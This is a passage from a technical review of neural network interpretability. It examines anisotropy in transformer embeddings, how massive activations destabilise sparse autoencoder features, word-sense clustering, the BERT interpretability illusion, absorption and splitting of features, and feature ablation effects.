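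The evidence on whether models need these coordinates is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero near the end of the network. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the ones that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) set single coordinates to zero in every layer after the input. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the most damaging coordinate for each school or university subject cut average accuracy from 73% to 22%. Nearly 90% of the ten most damaging coordinates were among the 100 with the largest average values. The results may differ because models use large coordinates in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

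Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue instead that anisotropy comes from the transformer's design. They found it in models that read characters or bytes, where rare vocabulary items, the cause proposed in earlier theories, should not be a problem. They also found it in transformers for speech and, with some exceptions, for images, while most of the convolutional image networks they tested had little or none. Attention takes dot products between a "query" vector from one token and "key" vectors from others. They propose that attention needs large dot products to concentrate on a few tokens, and that queries and keys with a shared offset can produce them. When they added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained layer, its attention became more concentrated. In checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average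 query and key moved along a common line as attention became more concentrated. These results make the mechanism plausible but do not show that a transformer has to use it.

The larger Pythia models are a counterexample. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that these models have isotropic embedding spaces and traced this to how training sets the final normalisation step. Their result seems to hold only for the end of the network. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in Pythia-1.4B's activations lies along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. It was 93–94% at two earlier layers and only 11% after the last block. A model that is isotropic where it makes its predictions can therefore be strongly anisotropic where researchers usually train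 SAEs.

### Origins, and current models

The clearest recent evidence for the role of attention comes from Jamba2, which alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. Mamba layers carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) recorded about 500,000 of Jamba2's residual-stream vectors. The first principal component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. However, attention is not the only possible source. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between raw states of Mamba-130M, which has no attention. The two findings are compatible because *Lost in State Space* measured the running states inside the layers, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream between them.

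In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent tokens cluster tightly around their typical positions, which hides the curvature of the space, and that training then amplifies a few flat directions. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the input vectors of more frequent tokens moved less in later training (correlation about −0.5). The correlation was much weaker in one EuroBERT model and slightly positive in another. More directly, they found that training gradients were unusually strong along the directions in which activations already varied.

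Other work on model geometry concerns weights rather than activations. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that the spread of the unembedding matrix depended strongly on two training settings, batch size and weight decay. The last-layer activations, which are closer to what Ethayarajh measured, varied much less. Among six current models, Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found that GPT-OSS-120B's input embedding table was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. Neither finding measures how far a word's vector changes between sentences.

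Newer models have not escaped anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared 21 models and give these figures for some of them:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Principal components needed for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
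| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine but very different geometries. Principal components describe variation around the mean, so OPT's vectors share a large offset and otherwise spread over thousands of directions. Subtracting the mean should remove most of the problem. In Qwen3-8B, the variation itself lies almost entirely in two directions, which would remain after the subtraction. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues had already argued in *IsoScore* that the average cosine of random pairs is not a suitable measure of isotropy.

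The choice of measure affects the results. Holmström and colleagues tested several measures of how far a model shares representations between languages. One that works mainly on the leading components gave both the multilingual XGLM and the mostly English OPT a score of 0.03. Another, based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full space, gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15, which fits much better with how well the two models transfer skills from English to other languages.

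### Massive activations and sparse autoencoders

Anisotropy matters for descriptions of units because SAEs learn from the same vectors. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called *massive activations*, at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Early feed-forward blocks produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that later tokens attend to largely regardless of content. An SAE has to reconstruct the massive activations along with the rest of the vector.

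Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE could use 64 features per token. They trained several SAEs per model from different random starting points, and counted a feature as reproduced if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. They also ranked features by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set the feature to zero.

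In the five worst-affected models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match.

The cause is that a single dominant direction has many equally good decompositions. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild (6, 0, 0), where the first number is the dominant direction. It could use one feature that points along (1, 0, 0). It could also use two features, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 5:

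$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 5\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) = (3,\ 4,\ 0) + (3,\ -4,\ 0) = (6,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The second numbers in (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0) cancel, so the two features add up to (6, 0, 0). Another training run might reach the same sum with features in the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which each have a cosine of only 0.36 with those in the first pair. Setting the first feature to zero leaves (3, −4, 0), which has an error of 4 in a direction that was never part of the signal. This error makes the feature look very important, and Delisle and Tan confirmed that such broken cancellations account for most of the damage in four of the models. A rule that allows 64 features of any size does not favour one decomposition over another. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the activations in GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%.

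The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy suffers as well. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the dominant direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained in the part of the variance where one would look for most of the information about the text.

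To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. Leaving features that overlap with this direction out of the ranking worked about as well. Only around 1% of active features cause the problem, so it does not discredit whole catalogues. But these features are concentrated at the top of importance rankings, where researchers often look for features to describe. In one test on Pythia-1.4B, a language model used descriptions of the 100 most important features to predict where they fire. Its score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 after the correction, where 0.5 is chance. Scores fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and the two Gemma models already had reproducible top features before the correction. A poor description of a top-ranked feature may therefore result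 from how the SAE split up one large direction, rather than from a change in the feature's meaning between contexts.

### Whether word senses form clusters

A model's vectors for an ambiguous word often fall into roughly separate groups, as they would if the model kept one vector per sense. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), by Reif and colleagues, describes a tool that retrieves 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word and plots BERT's vectors for it on a plane. The plot for "die" has three distinct clusters for three meanings, and within one of them the position of the vectors varies with the number of people dying. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so such plots need quantitative support. Some early support came from a simple classifier, described in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021), that assigns a word the most common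 sense among its nearest neighbours in the model's space. It matched or beat the best systems of its time on standard tests.

Recent measurements show that context separates the senses of a word, but incompletely. *Perturbation* (2026) uses 20 ambiguous words with 100 examples each, balanced across senses. For "square", which can be a shape, a company, a place in a town or a number such as 9, cosine similarity in the last layer of a modern version of BERT separated the senses with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that perturbs the model and compares the effects scored 0.94. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) reports three clusters for "run", corresponding roughly to running a program, running on a treadmill and running for office. The researchers set the number of clusters in advance, so the evidence for separation is that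 the clusters match the senses, not that there are three of them. Separately, a small network trained to recognise word senses from changes in the vectors was right about 85% of the time on examples it had not seen. Sorting a word's uses without a ready-made list of senses is harder, and is still an unsolved problem according to *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026).

Clustering by sense is compatible with Ethayarajh's point about function words, because a word's vectors can fall into groups by sense and still vary a great deal within each group. Garí Soler and Apidianaki argue in *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) that BERT's representations reveal how polysemous a word is and how cleanly its uses divide into senses. That could be true of nouns and verbs even if "the" varies more than any of them, since "the" appears in almost every kind of sentence. Polysemy would then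 be one of several causes of variation, so low self-similarity alone would not show that a word is polysemous.

Cosine similarity can also miss distinctions that the model uses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examines GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, on words such as "bank" and "mouse". As the title indicates, the representations can be close together while the predictions differ. A large offset shared by both representations is enough to produce this pattern. If the unembedding vector for some token is (0, 5, −5), the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) give it logits of 5 and −5, even though their cosine is 0.99. The paper also cites earlier work in which chat models rated how similar two uses of a word are. Their ratings agreed moderately with human judgements but barely with the similarities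 between the models' own internal representations.

### From whole vectors to single units

These measurements can't be used to tell whether a unit changed its meaning. As with the toy lion, a word's vector can change because different features are active. For example, a stream might have three numbers, where K writes to the first, a feature for letters writes to the second and a feature for timetables writes to the third. If "Tuesday" is (2, 3, 0) in a letter and (2, 0, 3) in a timetable, its two vectors have a cosine of 4/13, or 0.31. The word is highly contextual by Ethayarajh's measure, but K has an activation of 2 in both texts and fires for the same reason. Features that each stand for one sense of a word would also produce clusters of word senses, without any feature changing its rule. To find out whether SAE features change their meaning, researchers have to test them directly on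 ambiguous words.

High similarity is no evidence of stability either. If the stream is (2, 10) in one text and (0, 10) in another, the cosine similarity is 0.98, even though K, which writes to the first number, fires in the first text but not in the second.

Measuring one coordinate at a time addresses the question more directly. Roh and colleagues studied large coordinates in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, listing the 100 tokens with the highest values for each coordinate in school mathematics questions and again in biology questions. For coordinate 334, 53% of the tokens in the mathematics list were mathematical terms, and 84% of those in the biology list were biological terms. The tokens changed, but "words that indicate the subject" describes both lists, so the coordinate may well follow the same rule in both subjects.

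Coordinate 1046 looks more like a unit whose meaning depends on context. Its top 100 tokens in mathematics were mostly numbers, variables and operators, while in biology the largest group, at 44%, was ordinary words. But the lists could differ even if the coordinate responds to numbers in the same way in both subjects, because biology questions have fewer equations and ordinary words with much lower values could fill the remaining places. Comparing the coordinate's values on numbers and symbols in biology questions with its values on the same tokens in mathematics would test this.

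## What the same unit responds to across corpora, activation strengths and word senses

Roh and colleagues compared a coordinate's top tokens in two school subjects. The method comes from a 2021 study of BERT, which showed that a unit can seem to have a clear meaning in one corpus and an equally clear but unrelated meaning in another.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT one at a time. For each sentence they kept a single vector, the last layer's output at a marker token that stands for the whole text. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they listed the ten sentences in each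 corpus that gave it the highest values.

In the Quora data, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are questions about what a particular song means. In the question-answering passages, they open with a date and report an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they describe a character taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could describe the neuron simply, but the description would depend on which list they saw.

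To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each list, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean number of sentences fitting the pattern |
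|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average may come from only about six neurons. The study counts 25 annotated neurons, but 25 is also the total over the four corpora, so each neuron would have been counted four times if the annotators saw it in every corpus. The top sentences for random directions were as easy to describe as those for neurons, even though nobody would expect a random direction to stand for anything.

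Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for this. The first two concern how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each corpus occupies its own region, so a linear classifier can tell which corpus a sentence came from. Suppose each sentence is represented by two numbers. One corpus has questions about songs near (5, 1) and about mathematics near (1, 5), while another has sentences about battles near (4, −2) and census figures near (−3, 2). If a neuron's activation equals the first number, its highest-ranked sentences will be about songs in the first corpus and battles in the second. Ranking sentences along the random direction (0.6, 0.8) gives equally coherent results, with mathematics at the top in the first corpus and battles in the second. The third cause is that some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

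They distinguish three ways in which a model can store a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one corpus. A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. A list of the ten inputs that most activate a unit can reflect any of the three, but only a global concept supports a context-free description.

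One test for global directions used 915 common tokens. Each corpus was sorted into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, to check whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In each corpus, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. Global directions still seem to exist, because the token's frequency rose in all four corpora or fell in all four for about 1.6% of pairs. The single-corpus rates imply that this would happen for only about 0.06% of pairs if trends in different corpora were unrelated.

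The evidence that annotators were mostly seeing local clusters is weaker. It rests on a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the sentences in a list resemble one another as near neighbours do. Lists with a pattern averaged 0.026 and lists without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both averages are very low.

BERT processed each sentence separately, so a sentence has the same activation whichever corpus it comes from. The lists differ because the corpora contain different sentences, and no list compares the same kind of sentence in two settings. The illusion therefore does not show that what activates neuron 221 changes between corpora. The lists also cover different activation strengths. In 62% of the comparisons between two corpora, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists did not overlap, so every sentence on one list had a higher activation than every sentence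 on the other.

The study's evidence about units is now mostly of historical interest, because few people today describe the coordinates of a BERT sentence vector. But its advice to check a description on several corpora still applies, and later studies have found related problems in larger models and in SAE features.

### Activation ranges

If different corpora select different activation strengths, each strength may have its own meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called NeuronLens. The neurons it studies are also coordinates of a layer's output, in Llama-3.2-3B and in versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify texts. The concepts are the class labels of standard datasets, such as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech for news stories.

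A neuron's activations on texts of one class form roughly a bell curve, and in the neurons that respond most strongly the curves for different classes have different centres. NeuronLens therefore assigns each concept a range of the neuron's values,

$$[\,\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \ \mu + \tau\sigma\,]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts of that class. The multiple $\tau$ is 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve.

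Ranges this wide can overlap heavily. Suppose two classes have curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. The range for the first class runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and contains 69% of the second class's activations. The means would have to be 5 apart for the two ranges not to overlap. In GPT-2's early layers the curves largely overlap, and begin to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Example texts from Llama also suggest a gradual change. For neuron 1525, news stories near the middle of the Sci/Tech curve are about microchips, while those near its upper edge move towards business topics such as subscription plans and stock exchanges.

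To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one class at a time. They set 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to zero in Llama and 50% in the other models. They did this either for every text or only when a neuron's value fell in the target class's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
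|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Intervening on a range of a neuron's activations had smaller side effects than intervening on the whole neuron. It also raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 7.0 to only about 8, compared with about 12 for the whole neuron. Neither method reduced BERT's accuracy on the other classes. In Llama, however, even the range method reduced that accuracy by 48 to 66 points, so the ranges were far from specific to their concepts.

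The losses on the target class are predictably similar, because a range that contains nearly 99% of the target's activations leads to almost the same edits on target texts as zeroing the neuron outright. The gain on other classes comes from activations outside the range, and any neuron whose average activation differs between classes would produce some gain. The experiment also doesn't address the BERT illusion, because the ranges come from the same dataset as the texts used to test them. "Values from 0.3 to 0.8 indicate business" is still a context-free description, and someone would have to check it on a second corpus.

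### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

If each SAE feature has a single meaning, it should need no such ranges. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked this by hand for a few features of Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer and descriptions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Over 150 features across the model's 32 layers have descriptions that mention coffee.

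One unit, in layer 18, has the description "mentions of coffee and related terms", which is largely accurate. The unit fires on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and on "coffee" at the end of a string of nonsense, but not on specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "crema".

Another feature in the same layer is described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", and does not fire on "coffee" alone. Whether it fires depends heavily on context, but the rule it follows may well be the same in every context. The explainer model was probably given many examples with cups of coffee and glasses of wine, and described the usual drinks instead of the phrases that come before them.

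Dependence on context can also be harmless to a feature's description. One feature in layer 17 fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This is what we would expect from its description, which covers coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance.

Ronge and colleagues found several other descriptions that were too narrow or wrong. A feature described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on the exposure setting of a camera. A feature in layer 29 for "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin", and a feature for Morocco fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

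They also compared five coffee features in layer 18. For each one, they chose ten terms that fit its description, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about cafés. Only two of the five sets of terms activated their matching feature more strongly than the other four features. They suspect that the SAE has split one coffee concept into several near-duplicate features. However, one of the features depends on the phrase "cup of", so short terms are a poor test of it, and it scored low on all five sets.

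These tests used only a few hand-picked features and short phrases, so they don't show how common the errors are. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature or its description is at fault in a case like "exposure".

### Features whose topic changes with the text

Some features are harder to describe well. A few SAE features are *dense*, meaning they fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many dense features in Gemma 2 2B come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the two features together represent positions along one line through the activation space.

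In the middle layers, some of these pairs seem to divide up whatever topics a text contains. In one text, feature 7541 of layer 12 fires on passages with facts about a casino, and its partner, feature 2009, fires on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, feature 7541 fires on passages about healthcare and feature 2009 on passages about a press conference. Sun and colleagues call such features *context-binding* and suggest that they may work like registers, which hold whichever idea is active.

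A language model described feature 7541 from five passages at a time. When all five came from one text, its descriptions were often specific, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" or a reference to one series of novels. When the five came from different texts, the descriptions became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

Specific descriptions within one text prove little, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because the explanation of any feature can overfit the text it comes from. If five passages came from an article on Ethiopian farms, even the stable coffee feature might be described as "Ethiopian coffee farming". Vague descriptions across texts are stronger evidence. Passages from five unrelated articles should still show that the coffee feature is about coffee, but passages from different texts showed no common topic for feature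 7541.

At least three explanations are possible. The feature could bind to a different topic in each text. It could stand for one abstract property that the explainer model cannot name, which Sun and colleagues say is difficult to rule out. It could also be a noisy mixture of several sparse features, as they think some dense features are. Their steering experiment favours the binding explanation, since steering along these directions brought up ideas from the text the model was processing.

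If a feature does bind to topics, its description could still be a rule, like the rule for "I". An example is "the topic now under discussion, of the two that this text alternates between". This rule names no subject matter and could be true in every text. It would be informative only if it let us predict which topic goes with 7541 and which with 2009 in a new text.

### Whether a feature follows the sense of a word

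Ambiguous words allow a more controlled test, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset, with each pair sharing a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs, as with a space in the jungle and a space between someone's teeth, and different senses in the rest, as with outer space and the space between the teeth. The researchers kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small.

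For each sentence, the model's activations at the shared word are passed through an SAE, and the feature with the highest activation is recorded as the top feature. Ideally, two sentences have the same top feature exactly when they use the word in the same sense. *Recall* is the share of same-sense pairs that have the same top feature, and *specificity* is the share of different-sense pairs that have different top features. Since the two kinds of pair are equally common, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and guessing gives 50%.

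Some features follow the sense of a word. Minegishi and colleagues multiplied a top feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. When "space" meant outer space, the highest-scoring tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it meant the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The results for "ball" were less convincing, since the top token for the formal dance sense was "oons", which completes "balloons".

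Overall, the features did only moderately well. In SAEs trained on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the dictionary grew from 8 to 64 times the length of the vector, and then levelled off. They also tested SAEs that other researchers had published:

| Model under study | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
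| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

In Gemma, the top feature was the same in 74% of same-sense pairs and 70% of different-sense pairs, so it depended very little on the word's sense.

The type of SAE also mattered. Minegishi and colleagues compared the ReLU design with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero. Both alternatives were designed to improve the trade-off between copying the input accurately and keeping few features active. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same sense). ReLU reached 0.76, while the best versions of JumpReLU and TopK reached 0.67 and 0.66. An SAE with the same top feature in every pair would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so the two newer designs did no better than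 one that ignored senses. But the ReLU SAE was hardly sparse, with 531 features active at once on a vector of 768 numbers.

Specificity increased from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward. It was higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention than for those trained on the residual stream or the feed-forward block, which makes sense because a token can get information about its neighbours only through attention. But noise can also produce high specificity. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE whose top feature was random would score almost 100%. Reconstruction errors also grew in the deeper layers, and the attention SAE had a lower F1 score than the other two. The higher specificity may therefore partly reflect less consistent features rather than better separation of word senses.

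A feature can fail this test without changing its meaning. As in Grindrod's example of "growing", the strongest feature may stand for the word itself, while weaker features carry information from the sentence. If a feature for the word "space" was strongest in both sentences, it would count as an error, although "the word 'space'" would describe it correctly. But if most of the passages that activated it most strongly happened to be about astronauts, a language model might describe it as "outer space", which would be wrong for the sentence about teeth.

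### Absorption and splitting

A feature can also fail to fire on particular words that it appears to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found one that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A different feature fires on "short" and carries the information about its first letter. The study introduced the term "absorption" for this effect, which also occurs in the "Lily" example.

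The penalty on large activations explains why this happens. If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" is (0, 1), the stream at "short" is (1, 1). Two pure features rebuild this as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with a total activation of 2. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with an activation of 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by merging the letter into the "short" feature and turning the general feature off at that word. The general feature's encoder row can become (1, −1), which gives 1 for a stream of (1, 0) at "snake" and 0 at "short".

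Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing wherever the more specific concept was present. In Gemma, the direction of the "short" feature had only a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth the size of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested.

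*Feature splitting* occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it in terms of the sets of inputs on which features fire. If a broad feature fires on the set $\theta$ and its replacements fire on $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$, splitting means that

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

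Chanin and colleagues found a split into two features, one for lower-case "l" at the start of a token and one for upper-case "L". They consider this largely harmless, because both features are easy to identify. Splitting can be more of a problem if no general feature remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks without one for punctuation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations even when it splits one of the network's features into several.

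Absorption can look like dependence on context. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for numbers that may stop firing on dates and percentages once the SAE has separate features for them. The description "numbers other than dates and percentages" would then be correct in both recipes and company reports. The description "numbers" would work well in recipes but often fail in company reports full of percentages, so a comparison of the two corpora would wrongly suggest that the feature means something different in finance.

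### Units with stable triggers

Some units behave consistently across kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied *next-token neurons*, which promote a particular token. They scored each neuron by the largest dot product between the vector it writes and the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They then searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic papers, for those that activated these neurons most.

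They argue that such neurons may avoid the BERT illusion, since a neuron that predicts "go" is likely to do so in any kind of text. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they examined included prompts from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most often from four. This is better evidence of stability than a list from a single corpus.

Context still affects what activates these neurons. Attention consists of several parallel units called heads, and different heads can activate the same neuron in different phrases. One head activates the neuron for "number" before rankings such as "number one", while another activates it in phrases such as "passport number". The neuron has the same function in both cases, so "places where the next word is likely to be 'number'" describes its triggers better than "rankings", which leaves out phrases like "passport number".

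Neo and colleagues chose these neurons for their output, so its consistency is partly a result of the selection. They examined only the strongest activations, and they accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Their descriptions of when each head is active scored only about 0.58 on average for GPT-2 Large, where guessing would score roughly 0.5.

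Dense features, which fire on a large share of all tokens, can also have stable meanings. Sun and colleagues found some that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Inserting extra line breaks into the text did not affect one paragraph feature, so it seems to follow real paragraphs rather than formatting. In layer 25, near the end of the model, other dense features promote or suppress tokens by their first letter. For one of these, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R.

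### Wrong descriptions and shifting units

A wrong description can produce the same pattern of errors as a unit whose rule changes with context. The description "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" will fail mainly in texts about photography, and the errors would appear in the same texts if the feature really did change its meaning there. The trigger and the kind of text usually occur together, as closing brackets and code do.

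For most of the failures above, it is possible to write a single rule that covers both the successes and the exceptions:

| Description | Observed failure | A rule that would cover both |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Fires on camera exposure | The word "exposure" |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Fires on "coffin" | The token "coff" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Fires on "cup of poison", silent on "coffee" alone | Words that follow "cup of" or "drank" |
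| Starts with S | Silent on "short" | Starts with S, except words whose own feature has absorbed the letter |
| Feature 7541, by text: a band, a book series | No shared topic across texts | Possibly the current one of two topics |

The first three rules are short and make testable predictions. For example, the feature for drinks should fire on "gravel" in "a cup of gravel". The rule for "starts with S" needs a list of exceptions, but the list is the same in every kind of text. Feature 7541 is the only one for which a rule that changes with context is a serious possibility, and other explanations have not been ruled out.

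A direct test of such cases keeps the trigger fixed and changes only the surrounding text, as Ronge and colleagues did on a small scale with "Africa" and "coffee". Comparing top passages from more corpora would not settle them, because each new corpus changes both the triggers and their surroundings. For feature 7541, one could copy the casino passage word for word into several unrelated articles. If the feature stands for an abstract property of the passage, it should fire on every copy. If it is tied to topics, its partner should fire instead on some copies, depending on what the rest of the article is about.

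## What changing a unit does in different contexts

Researchers can test whether a unit responds consistently to a trigger by keeping the trigger fixed and changing the surrounding text. To test whether the unit's effect on the model's predictions is also consistent, they change the unit itself in many texts and compare how the predictions change. They can remove the unit's contribution (ablation) or add its direction to the stream at a chosen strength (steering). In theory the effect can vary from text to text, but how much it varies in real models has to be measured.

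### Removing one feature in many texts

Hoang and colleagues made the most direct measurement, using a method they call feature-effect geometry analysis. They studied Gemma-2-2B using three SAEs trained on its residual stream after layer 12 of 26, each with about 65,000 features. One SAE uses ReLU, one uses TopK, and the third is a Matryoshka SAE, a TopK variant in which smaller dictionaries nest inside larger ones.

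For each text in which a feature fires, the experiment runs the later layers twice. The first run starts from the SAE's full reconstruction of the stream, and the second starts from the same reconstruction without the feature. The effect of removing the feature is the second run's logits minus the first's, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Both runs start from the reconstruction so that the SAE's reconstruction error isn't counted as part of this effect.

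Hoang and colleagues count a feature's effects as sharing a direction if their mean cosine similarity over all pairs of texts is at least 0.80. This measure is Ethayarajh's self-similarity, applied to a feature's effects instead of a word's vectors.

Suppose removing unit K changes the logits of "noon" and "7" by (−2, 0) in a letter, (−4, −3) in a diary and (0, −2) in a timetable. Cosine ignores length and compares only the directions, which are (−1, 0), (−0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1). The cosines between pairs of contexts are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.47, so the effect of removing K does not have the same direction in all three contexts.

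The effects can still follow a pattern when the mean is low. They might lie along one line but point in opposite directions in different texts, form a few tight clusters, or stay within a small subspace. In the example, the best single direction accounts for two thirds of the variation in direction, and two directions account for all of it because there are only two logits. Hoang and colleagues test for each of these patterns in turn. If none fits, they call the effects diffuse if the effects spread over many dimensions and "undefined" otherwise.

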